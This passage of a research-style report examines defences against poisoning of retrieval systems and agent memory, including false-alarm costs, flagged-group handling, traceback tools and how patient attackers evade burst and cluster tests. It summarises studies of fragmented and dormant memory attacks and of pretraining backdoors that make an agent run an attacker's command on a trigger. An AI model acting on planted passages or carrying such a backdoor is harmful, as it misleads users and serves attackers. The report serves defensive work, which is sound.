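These break-even points are based only on attacks that get a planted passage into the top five. For a shop that sees one such attack in 10,000 questions, either mode would do more harm than good unless a planted answer was more than about 800 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake.

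### Harmless events that look coordinated

Many false alarms come from events that really are coordinated, or that prompt independent people to write about the same thing at once.

| Harmless event | Signals it sets off |
|---|---|
| Breaking news | An arrival burst, similar embeddings and links to the same few sources |
| A wire story printed by many newspapers | Copied text, near-identical embeddings and outlets that publish in step |
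| A bulk import | Thousands of documents with one writer, one batch and almost one arrival time |
| Translations of one article | Shared links and layout, plus similar embeddings if the encoder handles several languages |
| A campaign by real volunteers | A rise in first-time writers, an arrival burst and accounts that cover the same topics in step |

Bulk imports are a particular problem for rules that combine signals. If a company loads its old manuals in one run, any four manuals retrieved together have the same writer, the same batch tag and nearly the same timestamp. All three of MemShield's features then reach the highest value possible for four memories, so requiring several signals at once wouldn't prevent a false alarm. The operator could exempt scheduled imports from the timing test, but a document planted in one of those imports would be exempt too.

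Copies of a wire story have different writers, but their matching text identifies them as a group. Grouping them is correct because they are not independent sources, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the story is false.

Volunteers are even harder to distinguish from poisoners. Suppose 40 nurses join an online encyclopedia on the same Saturday to improve its articles on vaccines. Their accounts are new, their edits arrive together, and they cite the same handbook. Like the members of r/poisonai, they are real people. Metadata about timing and authorship can reveal both groups, but someone has to read what they wrote to tell them apart.

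Genuine corrections cause a similar problem, as with the fire-safety amendment that a filter could not distinguish from a planted document.

### A detector tested on parliaments and academics

Most tests of coordination detectors compare known campaigns with random accounts, which rarely coordinate. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) used a harder test in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*. They compared ten campaigns that Twitter had exposed, most attributed to states, with four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of accounts.

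For each day or week, they connected accounts that behaved alike in any of six ways, such as posting the same text, hashtag or web link within a minute of each other. They described each of the six networks with seven numbers, including its size and the average number of connections per account. They then trained a classifier on the previous 60 days to predict whether a group's latest activity came from a campaign.

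The table shows the results for weekly activity. In the first two rows, the classifier had seen the same campaigns and communities in training, and in the last two it had not.

| Test | Share of cases from campaigns | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups | 1 in 4 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Known groups | 1 in 10 | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| New groups | 1 in 3 | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| New groups | 1 in 9 | 28.3% | 71.5% |

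The last two rows usually apply to an operator of a knowledge base, because the next attacker will probably be someone new. In both rows, the precision and base rate imply a likelihood ratio of about 3, which is approximate because the published figures are averages over many days. Most of the drop in precision from 60 to 28 percent therefore seems to come from the lower base rate. If one group in a thousand were a campaign, a likelihood ratio of 3 would give a precision of about 0.3 percent.

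The results were poor partly because campaigns differ from one another and change over time. Accounts in one Saudi campaign posted identical tweets for most of 2018, then switched to mainly sharing the same links and hashtags. Training the classifier on one campaign often did little to help it detect the next.

Legitimate groups change too. Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook a legitimate group for a campaign. They could explain three of them:

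- Members of Congress were responding to the State of the Union address in February 2019.
- Members of Congress were responding to the president's declaration of a national emergency the same month.
- British members of Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday, which commemorates the war dead.

The State of the Union also lowered precision in the easier test, where the classifier had already learned Congress's normal behavior. An operator could relax the threshold on such dates, but the other seven days had no obvious event and fairly little coordinated activity. Most errors in any one run also fell on days the classifier did not consistently get wrong, so making exceptions for particular dates would prevent only some of them.

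Vargas and colleagues recommend treating coordination as a matter of degree and giving the results to human analysts as evidence. They warn that a yes-or-no decision could lead a platform to lock or suspend legitimate accounts. Their test is limited because four communities can't represent all legitimate activity and the ten campaigns are ones that Twitter had found.

Clean examples from one quiet month are a poor basis for a knowledge base's threshold. The examples should include news events, imports and volunteer projects, even though including them raises the threshold and lets more attacks through.

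### Who bears the cost

The most visible effect of false alarms is the time reviewers spend on them. If a person needs two minutes per document, reviewing everything CleanBase flagged in the Natural Questions store would take about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. At MemShield's measured rate, an agent that answers 10,000 questions a day would produce about 960 false alarms a day, which would take 32 hours to review at the same speed. The University of Texas lecture warns that people may disable or ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

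New writers have no record to count in their favour, and several of the methods treat their newness as evidence against them. If the operator withholds a newcomer's first documents, the newcomer can't build the record of accurate work that would clear later ones. A writer who has contributed to the store for ten years is much less likely to face this problem.

Small languages are at a disadvantage because few people write in them. If three volunteers write almost everything about a region in its own language, any four of their passages must include at least two by the same person, so MemShield's writer overlap for those passages can't fall below 0.25. An encoder trained mostly on English may also place unrelated passages in a small language too close together. Simply relaxing the rules would be risky because Carlini and colleagues found that many smaller Wikipedia editions were easier to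 poison than the English one.

An overall false-positive rate can hide this kind of unfairness. Suppose 5 percent of documents are in small languages, and a detector wrongly flags 20 percent of them but 1 percent of the rest. The overall rate is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1, or just under 2 percent, about the same as CleanBase's average. An operator should measure the rate separately for each language and for new writers.

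False alarms can harm users in ways they may never notice. When a filter wrongly removes the only document on a subject, the system may respond "I don't know" or give a wrong answer based on the model's training. Users can't tell from the response that a better source was in the store.

### Whether redundancy makes wrongful removal harmless

A scan that removes 2 percent of documents would have little effect on average results even if no two documents overlapped, because about 98 percent of the sources would remain. So although CleanBase's deletions barely affected ordinary questions, this doesn't show that redundancy makes its false alarms nearly harmless, as Jin and colleagues argue.

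CleanBase's test on questions written from wrongly flagged documents is more informative. On SciFact, the share of source documents that the retriever found fell from 100 to 78.3 percent. The published percentages are consistent with the retriever missing the source for five of 23 questions. CleanBase flagged roughly five harmless documents in that store, so the loss may come entirely from questions whose source it had deleted.

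The model could still answer correctly after a false alarm removed a document if another document contained the same fact. Jin and colleagues measured how closely the model's answers matched reference answers, and with CleanBase the average score fell only from 83.4 to 82.8. But this score isn't very sensitive to missing sources. PromptGuard, another detector, deleted the sources for most of the questions and reduced retrieval from 93.8 to 10.3 percent, yet the score fell only to 73.8. CleanBase reduced retrieval by about a tenth as much, which would correspond to a drop of about one point. The actual drop of 0.6 points is therefore weak evidence that other documents supplied the missing facts.

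By contrast, most of the clean Natural Questions queries on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy relied on a single source. Near-copies accounted for only 1 percent of these queries, so removing duplicates before filtering would hardly reduce the loss of accuracy.

When the filter removed passages for clean questions, Li and colleagues replaced them with lower-ranked search results. Accuracy on those questions rose from 14.5 to 27.9 percent, higher than the 21.9 percent without any filter. An operator can't assume the same gain during an attack, because the lower-ranked results may also contain planted passages.

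The number of documents that contain the same information probably depends on the subject. Hundreds of pages give the population of France, but there may be only one on how to reset a discontinued thermostat. Burst tests work best on quiet subjects like the thermostat, where a wrongly removed document is least likely to have a substitute.

The decision rule can take this into account. In the product-support example, a false alarm cost $10 and the operator needed a likelihood ratio of 20. If the flagged page is the only one on its subject and withholding it would cost $100, the required ratio rises to 200. A program could estimate how many substitutes a document has by temporarily removing it and checking whether the system still answers questions on its subject correctly.

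### What defences cost when nobody is attacking

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured false alarms in conversations that contained no attack at all. The test used five long conversations from LoCoMo, a dataset for testing memory, and 255 questions about them. Each defence ran three times on every conversation. Three of the four defences acted before the agent saved anything:

- Sanitization looked for wording typical of an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.
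- A provenance check gave less weight to memories from untrusted sources.
- Anomaly detection asked a language model whether each turn of the conversation looked suspicious.

The fourth defence, a reranker, asked a language model whether each retrieved memory was trustworthy and dropped those that were not.

The first results suggested that the reranker was expensive. It rejected 33.6 percent of the memories it judged and lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. But Bhowmik had used one model for the reranker and its answers and another for the undefended comparison. A corrected version of the paper attributed about two-thirds of the lost accuracy to the change of model. With the same model throughout, the results were:

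| Defence | False alarms | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |

Using all four defences together increased token use by 4.5 percent and caused no measurable loss of accuracy. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and commercial services usually charge by the token.

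The zero for the provenance check is less reassuring than it looks, because LoCoMo doesn't record where each turn came from, so the check could never have raised an alarm. Bhowmik doesn't treat the gain from anomaly detection as a real benefit. Blocking one turn changes the memories the agent extracts afterwards, and random differences between stores moved accuracy in one conversation by up to 9 points even when no defence had blocked anything. With this much noise, the experiment could easily miss a loss of one or two points.

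Accuracy also did not show how much evidence the reranker withheld. The reranker dropped only 2.2 percent of the memories it judged, but it judged ten per question, so it dropped at least one memory for 14.9 percent of questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories, and Bhowmik settled four uncertain cases. Only two of the 50 had content that justified dropping them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the answer was right without the defence and wrong with it.

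None of these defences tests for coordination, so the figures can't be used to estimate the harm from false alarms in burst tests or cluster filters. The same method would work for those detectors, since any group they flag in an attack-free store is a false alarm.

The reranker made its decisions without seeing the question or the part of the conversation that a memory came from. Bhowmik suggests giving it both, which would use more tokens, but has not tested whether this reduces the false alarms.

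## Handling a flagged group

If attacks are rare, an operator who deletes every flagged document will mostly delete harmless ones. It is usually better to start with a mild response and move to a harsher one if further checks support it.

| Response | Effect on answers | Cost if the group is harmless | Probability of poisoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | None | Almost nothing | Any |
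| Lower the ranking | The documents reach the model only if little else matches the question | $5 | 0.5% |
| Cap the group | The model receives at most one passage from it | $20 | 2% |
| Hide until checked | The documents disappear for now | $100 | 9% |
| Remove | The documents disappear for good | $5,000 | 83% |

The costs are invented, with a missed attack set at $1,000. The last column divides the cost of a false alarm by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed attack. This assumes every response is fully effective, which makes the milder ones look better than they are.

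When one batch in a thousand was poisoned, a batch flagged by MemShield had about a 1 percent chance of being poisoned. That justifies ranking the batch lower but nothing harsher. Removing it requires much stronger evidence because a mistaken removal is permanent. Hiding a batch does less harm than removing it only if someone checks it afterward.

### Lowering the ranking or withholding a passage

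Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source. In a store of 120 health documents, this raised the share of relevant results in the top five from 48 to 72 percent. The unreliable sources were already labeled in that test's metadata, but in practice identifying them is the hard part.

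An operator could apply the same kind of weight to a flagged group. If its passages have a similarity of 0.90 and the weight is 0.8, they score 0.72. On a busy topic, five other passages probably score higher and push the group out of the top five. If the next-best passage scores only 0.60, the group stays at the top. A wrongly flagged manual for a discontinued thermostat would therefore remain available, but so would a planted page on a subject that nobody else has written about.

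A system can also withhold a group from one answer while leaving it in the store. GuardRAG does this by dropping the most suspicious cluster of retrieved passages for each question. In the main tests by Jiao and colleagues, it removed 87 to 100 percent of the planted passages it retrieved and up to 10 percent of the legitimate ones.

Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also judge each page separately for each question, so no publisher gets a permanent label. They look for undisclosed interests, such as a review site's commission on the products it recommends. Their method can accept a page, send it to a reviewer, leave it out of the answer, or include it with a note about the source's interest.

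Their figures show how quickly a strict threshold uses up evidence. Reviewers scored 200 real pages from 0 to 1 for 20 questions, and Zhou and colleagues calculated what would remain if a system withheld every page at or above a threshold:

| Threshold | Evidence kept, weighted by rank | Questions with at least three pages left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 79.5% | 20 of 20 |
| 0.50 | 61.7% | 19 of 20 |
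| 0.40 | 45.9% | 17 of 20 |

The calculation used the reviewers' scores, so it doesn't include the mistakes an automatic classifier would make. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested whether adding a note improves the answers.

### Counting linked sources as one vote

A cap limits a group's influence without anyone deciding whether the group is malicious. The model for this comes from online voting, where one person with a thousand accounts could cast a thousand votes. Tran, Min and colleagues, in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, describe SumUp, a 2009 system that uses a network of trust links between users. Both users have to agree to a link. A trusted account, the vote collector, gathers the votes:

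1. The collector divides a supply of tickets among its links. The supply roughly matches the number of honest votes it expects.
2. Each account that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its links to accounts further from the collector.
3. Each link can carry one vote, plus one more for every ticket that passed along it.
4. The program counts a vote only if it finds a path to the collector with spare capacity.

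The tickets run out a few steps from the collector, and every link beyond that point can carry only one vote. An attacker with a thousand fake accounts behind a single link to an honest user therefore gets one vote. If the collector later marks a vote as false, SumUp reduces the capacity of the links that carried it and eventually cuts off repeat offenders.

Tran and colleagues gave an attacker 100 links to honest users in networks that included YouTube and Flickr. Their vote-counting system, SumUp, counted about one false vote per link. It also counted over 90 percent of the honest votes when fewer than 1 percent of honest users voted. On Digg, a news site that ranked articles by votes, it flagged hundreds of "popular" articles as suspicious. Tran and colleagues inspected a sample of these and found strong evidence of Sybil attacks on at least half of the sample.

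Most knowledge bases have no network of mutual trust. An operator can instead group writers who share a server, an upload address or a parent document, and let each group supply at most one passage per question. If one group holds three of the top five places, the cap cuts it to one, and the next two passages move up. The attacker then needs three groups that look unconnected to regain a majority. This makes the attack only modestly harder, since even SumUp would give five votes to an attacker with five trust links.

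Capping each writer is simpler and needs no grouping, but an attacker can avoid the cap by opening one account per document. The operator could also cap the total from all writers who joined in the past month. This would restrict attackers who use their new accounts within that month, but it would also restrict genuine newcomers.

### What a cap costs when the sources are independent

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives a formula for weighing conflicting sources. If a source is right with probability A and a question has n possible wrong answers, each independent vote from such a source multiplies an answer's weight by nA/(1 − A).

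Suppose A = 0.8 and n = 5, so each vote multiplies the weight by 20. Three sources give answer X and two give answer Y. If all five are independent, X has a weight of 20³ = 8,000 and Y has 20² = 400. The other four possible answers have a weight of 1 each. The probability of X is 8,000/8,404, or 95 percent.

If the operator wrongly treats the three sources as one, the weight of X falls to 20 and its probability to 20/424, or about 5 percent, so the system would prefer Y. Counting one liar as three sources would be just as serious a mistake, because it would make a false claim look 95 percent certain.

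Shared mistakes can help an operator decide whether to group sources. A fact usually has one correct value and many possible wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on true statements but rarely on the same false one. In an example by Dong and colleagues, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The fourth and fifth sources copy from the third, which is wrong about three researchers, and a simple majority vote repeats all three mistakes. The first two sources agree on three researchers, all correctly, and the formula for detecting copying gives a 92 percent chance that these sources are independent. For the third and fourth sources, it gives a chance of over 95 percent that one copied from the other.

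This test requires the operator to know which shared statements are false. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that it also fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes. Records of where each text came from are more direct evidence. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) tests a system that raises its trust in a claim only when separate chains of sources support it. The system correctly did not raise its trust when the chains led back to a shared source.

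### Bounded Provisional Visibility

Checks take time, and a store that waits for them will be slower to answer questions about new events. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, propose a compromise in which each new document is visible for a limited time while the check runs:

- If the document passes before the deadline, it stays visible.
- If it fails, the system withdraws it.
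- If the deadline arrives first, the system hides the document, which can return only by passing the check.

A separate program enforces the deadlines, so a long queue of checks can't delay them. A document can therefore remain visible and unchecked for at most T + δ, where T is the time allowed and δ is the delay before searches stop returning it. In one database configuration, δ was usually 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, which adds substantially to a one-second deadline.

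Xu and colleagues tested the design on 600 newsgroup posts and six planted passages, with a deadline of one second and a checker that was always right. The table shows the results when checks were backed up. The counts are medians over five runs:

| Policy | Poisoned retrievals | When clean documents first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | At once |
| Visible during checks, no deadline | 34 | At once |
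| Visible during checks, one-second deadline | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Check first | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |

The deadline made no difference when checks kept up, and both policies that showed documents during checks had three poisoned retrievals. If checks fell behind, a longer deadline led to more poisoned retrievals, with 14 at two seconds.

The speed advantage over checking first is smaller than it appears in the table. During the backlog, every clean document reached its one-second deadline before its check finished. The documents were then hidden, typically for another 5.3 seconds, so they became permanently available at about the same time as under the check-first policy. Without a backlog, checking first took only 0.62 seconds. Few knowledge bases need to be faster than that, so checking first seems better whenever the checks are automatic. A deadline would be more useful if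 a person had to read each document and the queue lasted for days.

The design also depends on the checker being right, because the deadline limits only how long a document stays visible unchecked. Xu and colleagues tested a real detector that looked for repetition within a passage and unusual distance from other posts. It caught 125 of 128 planted passages of the type they had tuned it for, but only 4 of 64 when the attacker added natural-sounding text at the end. It also wrongly rejected 65 of 320 clean documents. Any planted passage that passes stays visible until someone finds it by other means. When the researchers made the checker pass three of the six planted passages, poisoned retrievals rose from 7 to 15.

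### Removing by item, batch or source

Once an operator is confident that a document is poisoned, they can use the lineage fields in the log to remove related documents too. Xu and colleagues compared removal by source, batch and item, and all three removed every planted document. Collateral removal of clean documents was about 83 percent by source, 43 percent by batch and zero by item.

Removing single items looks best here because the researchers knew exactly which items they had planted. An operator who has found three planted documents may not know about a fourth. Xu and colleagues recommend the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. If a password was stolen, everything uploaded with it is suspect, so removal by source makes sense. A corrupted loading run is a reason to remove that batch. The operator should remove single items only when the damage is clearly confined to them and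 the lineage records are reliable.

Removing a poisoned document also requires removing any text that software generated from it. In the building-regulations study, false claims survived in LightRAG's graph descriptions even when a filter blocked every planted passage. Restoring a backup can also bring back poisoned documents. Xu and colleagues advise keeping a record of every withdrawn document for as long as any copy exists and applying it whenever someone restores or rebuilds the store. Removing documents from a training corpus helps only models trained afterwards.

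### Tracing back from a wrong answer

Sometimes the metadata gives no warning and the first sign of an attack is a user's complaint. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which starts from the question and the wrong answer:

1. It retrieves the top five passages for the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each passage tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
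3. It removes the passages that do and retrieves replacements.
4. It repeats this until it has five passages that the language model considers harmless.

In tests with three attacks on three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the harmless ones. CleanBase has a similar false-positive rate, but most of its flags in a large store are wrong. RAGForensics's flags are more often correct because a complaint narrows the search from millions of passages to about ten, and about half of those ten were planted in these tests.

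A later system by much of the same team, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a language model to judge intent. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe how it first decides how far to search. It sorts the store by similarity to the question, gives the model five passages at a time, and stops when half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. If the five planted passages rank at the top, it stops after ten. It then scores each passage on three measures:

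- how close its embedding is to the question's
- how well a language model can predict the question from the passage
- how well the model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question

RAGOrigin puts the measures on a common scale, averages them into a score for each passage, and splits the passages into two clusters by score. It identifies the cluster with the higher average score as responsible.

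Across nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged no more than about 3 percent of harmless passages and missed about 1 percent or less of the planted ones. It outperformed RAGForensics most on four attacks that make the system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, RAGForensics missed 61 to 80 percent of the passages planted in those attacks, and the attacks still succeeded 68 to 93 percent of the time after it removed the ones it found. RAGOrigin reduced their success rate to zero. RAGOrigin worked equally well in a store of 16.7 million texts. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

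All the complaints in those tests came from real attacks, whereas most complaints in practice probably concern ordinary mistakes. RAGOrigin always splits the passages into two clusters, so it would flag some passages even when nobody had planted anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from its training. This check correctly identified 97 percent of ordinary mistakes. But if only one complaint in 100 came from an attack, about three of the other 99 would still be mistaken for attacks, so only about a quarter of the traces would be justified.

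RAGForensics instead tests the suspicious passages by removing them and asking the question again. If the answer doesn't change, the passages were probably not the cause. Neither test distinguishes a planted passage from an outdated page written in good faith. To do that, an investigator has to look at who wrote the passage and what else they added.

An attacker can use the complaint button to report a correct answer as wrong, so that the system removes the honest documents used to produce it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check each case. Tracing also can't begin until someone notices the error, and a customer who reaches a polite but fraudulent call centre may never report it.

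### Six documents from three new writers

Suppose a travel company's assistant draws on a public forum. One night, three accounts that were opened that week post six messages within 40 minutes, all giving the same refund number for a small airline. The topic normally gets one post a month, and the system flags the group.

A reviewer works through four checks, starting with the cheapest. The last column shows the probability of poisoning if each check points towards an attack:

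| Check | What would help clear the group | What would help condemn it | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and scheduled imports | The airline cancelled flights that day | Nothing explains the burst | 5% |
| Account records | Different addresses and varied interests | One upload address, and similar posts about 20 other airlines | 50% |
| The texts | Different first-hand details, or a named common source | The same mistake in the name of a fare, and no source | 67% |
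| The airline itself | It confirms the number | It has never used the number | 99% |

These figures are also invented. If one group in a thousand is poisoned and a flag multiplies the odds by 10, a flagged group has about a 1 percent chance of being poisoned. The four checks then multiply the odds by 5, 20, 2 and 50. The shared mistake adds little because the account records already suggest a single author.

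Given the costs in the first table, the operator would lower the group's ranking after the flag, cap it after the first check, hide it after the second, and remove it after the fourth. If flights really had been cancelled, the reviewer could stop at the first check unless the number looked wrong.

Account records alone can't show whether the group is malicious, because the airline's own support staff would also post from one address. The reviewer has to contact the airline using details from outside the knowledge base, such as those on a printed ticket. Asking the assistant for the number would be a mistake, because it could return one from the flagged entries.

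If the airline says the number isn't theirs, the operator should remove everything the three accounts posted, including the messages about other airlines. Removing the whole nightly batch would delete thousands of unrelated posts. The reviewer should also search for the number in other forms, since the Dark Sourcery scammers wrote theirs with emojis. The parent field can be used to find any summaries that repeat the number. The reviewer should test related questions too, because in experiments by Xu and colleagues, planted passages appeared for 12 to 38 percent of other questions on the same topic, but for none of 40 unrelated ones.

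If the airline confirms the number, the operator should restore the posts and record the decision so that the next scan doesn't flag them again. If the three accounts belong to the airline's staff, they should still count as one source.

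## Testing against patient and distributed attackers

In most published tests, the attacker plants documents quickly, from a few accounts and with similar wording. A careful attacker can avoid all three patterns, but each change has a drawback for the attacker.

| Evasion | Cost to the attacker | Signals it weakens | Signals it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Months in which the false claim has little support | Arrival bursts | Shared writers, similar embeddings |
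| Planting fewer documents | A smaller share of the top-k | Every test that needs a group | Each document's own writer and source |
| Using more writers | Accounts, addresses and the work of making each look genuine | Writer overlap, lockstep behaviour | Bursts, similar embeddings |
| Varying the text | Some computing, and sometimes a weaker attack | Copied text, tight clusters | Writers and arrival times |
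| Splitting the claim into harmless parts | The attack fails unless the system retrieves all the parts together | Checks on single documents | Writers and arrival times |

### How waiting weakens a burst

Suppose a topic normally gets r documents a day and an attacker adds N documents over T days. The normal count for that period averages rT. If arrivals follow the Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is √(rT), so the planted documents raise the count by this many standard deviations:

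signal = N / √(rT)

With r = 4, eight documents in one day give a signal of 8/√4 = 4. Over sixty days, the same eight give 8/√240, or about 0.5. The last column shows how often a burst test would catch the campaign if the operator set its false-positive rate at 1 percent:

| Days | Normal count | Signal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | about 90% |
| 4 | 16 | 2.0 | about 30% |
| 16 | 64 | 1.0 | about 8% |
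| 60 | 240 | 0.5 | about 3% |

Flagging topics at random would catch 1 percent, so the test is almost useless against a sixty-day campaign. These figures also overstate the test's performance, because they assume that the program counts over exactly the days the campaign lasted. If the program checked only daily counts, the average signal would be 0.07. Real arrivals also vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, which makes a slow campaign even harder to detect.

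The signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the time over which an attacker spreads the planted documents, so halving it takes four times as long. Waiting is impractical on a quiet topic. If a topic gets one document a month, eight documents planted over sixty days give a signal of 5.7, and the attacker would have to spread them over about 21 years to reduce it to 0.5.

Attackers can delay some false claims more easily than others. A fake refund number is as useful next year as it is today, but a false story about a candidate has to spread before the election. Waiting doesn't change the text or the writers, so an operator who keeps the log for years can still compare a new document with one from 2024.

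### Trust built over years

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes to its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin. In spring 2022 several little-known accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it the next month because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual.

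The xz Utils backdoor was an attack on software, but several of the checks described earlier would also have failed to catch it. Jia Tan had contributed mostly useful work for more than two years, so a score based on past accuracy would have been high. Jia Tan also signed the release with a valid key, so a signature check would have passed.

Some traces were there to find. The accounts that put pressure on Collin had almost no history elsewhere, and they made the same demand of the same person within a few months. Part of the malicious code was in the release package but missing from the public source files, so comparing the two would have revealed a difference. (Release packages often contain extra files for harmless reasons, which is probably why nobody looked.)

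Building one trusted identity took more than two years of skilled work. A well-funded attacker might put in that much work to corrupt a medical knowledge base, but someone running a refund scam probably wouldn't. An operator can lower a writer's suspicion score for a good record, but shouldn't exempt the writer from every test.

### A few hundred documents in a training corpus

An attacker needs to plant about five documents per question to poison a retrieval system. For training corpora, the best-known figure is 250 documents, which comes from experiments with backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a language model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger.

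Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest models', which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

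In further tests with another backdoor, the spacing of the poisoned documents during training made little difference. An attacker who published one page a week would evade any burst test and have 260 pages after five years. The slow pace probably wouldn't make the attack less effective, as long as the pages stayed online.

But the figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and extra clean training slowly weakened one of them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder behaviour, making an agent run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger, even after normal assistant training. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompts on which it ran the command at least once. For a model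 with 4 billion parameters and one type of trigger, it did so on 20 percent of prompts with 500,000 poisoned documents and 1.4 percent with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500, so the low figures are imprecise. Still, a complicated behaviour seems to need far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites:

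1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent.
2. In a simulation, the software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 percent of planted comments.
3. The usual filters for language and quality kept 5.5 percent of the pages that were left.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13 percent, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need about 6,300. Neither estimate accounts for moderators or spam filters, because the simulation replaced existing comments and did not post new ones.

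Thousands of attempts would show up as a large burst in the records of a company that runs comment sections for many websites. The corpus builder would see 250 comments on 250 unrelated pages, usually with no reliable record of who wrote them. The comment company is therefore best placed to detect this campaign, even though the campaign harms others.

### One document per question

A retrieval attack can be even smaller. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted only one document per question, which presented the false answer as a recent correction backed by several authorities. The attack succeeded on 61 to 91 percent of questions, depending on the model and dataset. However, the stores were tiny. For Natural Questions, the store held at most 127 clean passages instead of 2.7 million, so the planted document had very little competition. Success was lowest, at 61 to 63 percent, in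 the largest store, which held 9,139 clean passages, but the questions also differed.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) limited the attacker to a single passage of at most 100 words, which names the correct answer and then rejects it. The study tested eight models and five defences, including TrustRAG and RobustRAG. Success depended strongly on the model, and no defence stopped every attack in every setting.

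Filters that look for groups can miss a lone passage, but a campaign against 100 questions still needs 100 documents. Even if those documents cover unrelated subjects, they may share an upload address, a loading run or similar wording. For instance, when one step in ToxicRAG's program fails, the program uses a fixed list of generic review boards, which Lu and colleagues warn could produce repeated phrases. An operator could search the whole store for documents on different subjects that cite the same unknown authority.

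An attacker who targets one question with one document leaves no other documents to compare it with. Separate attackers with one document each can also look like a trend even though they aren't coordinating. Ahad and colleagues report that Microsoft's security team found 31 companies in 14 industries poisoning the memories of AI assistants over 60 days. Each company was presumably promoting itself, so they may have had no common operator.

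### Memories that are harmless apart

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built 1,227 test cases for agent memory, with three kinds of attack:

- A direct attack saves one openly harmful record.
- A fragmented attack spreads the claim over several records. One note might say that a company has two servers, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give an address for it that the attacker controls.
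- A dormant attack saves one record that does nothing until a certain task comes up, such as the monthly financial report.

The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models:

| Defence | Direct | Fragmented | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Ranking memories by the reliability of their source | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filtering out unusual memories | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
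| Checking consistency before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Ranking by source worked well against fragments, probably because pushing one fragment out of the results can break the whole claim. When Gao and colleagues traced the fragmented attacks through defences that check records before saving, they found that in 38.6 percent of cases the store had accepted the fragments but the agent did not retrieve all of them. When the agent did retrieve them all, the attack usually took effect. A dormant record does not depend on other fragments, and it probably matches its task very closely when the task arrives, so a lower ranking rarely keeps it out of the results.

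None of these defences compared writers or arrival times across records. That kind of test should suit fragments, because an agent has to retrieve them together and a program can then check whether they came from the same session. A dormant record is a single document, so the test would have no related records to compare it with.

### Many writers and AI-run personas

An attacker who spreads a campaign over many old accounts, with varied text and no links between them, avoids most of the group tests. Until recently the obstacle was labour. If a campaign needs 500 accounts, and each needs ten minutes of ordinary activity a week for a year to look genuine, the work takes about 4,300 hours, or more than two full-time jobs for that year.

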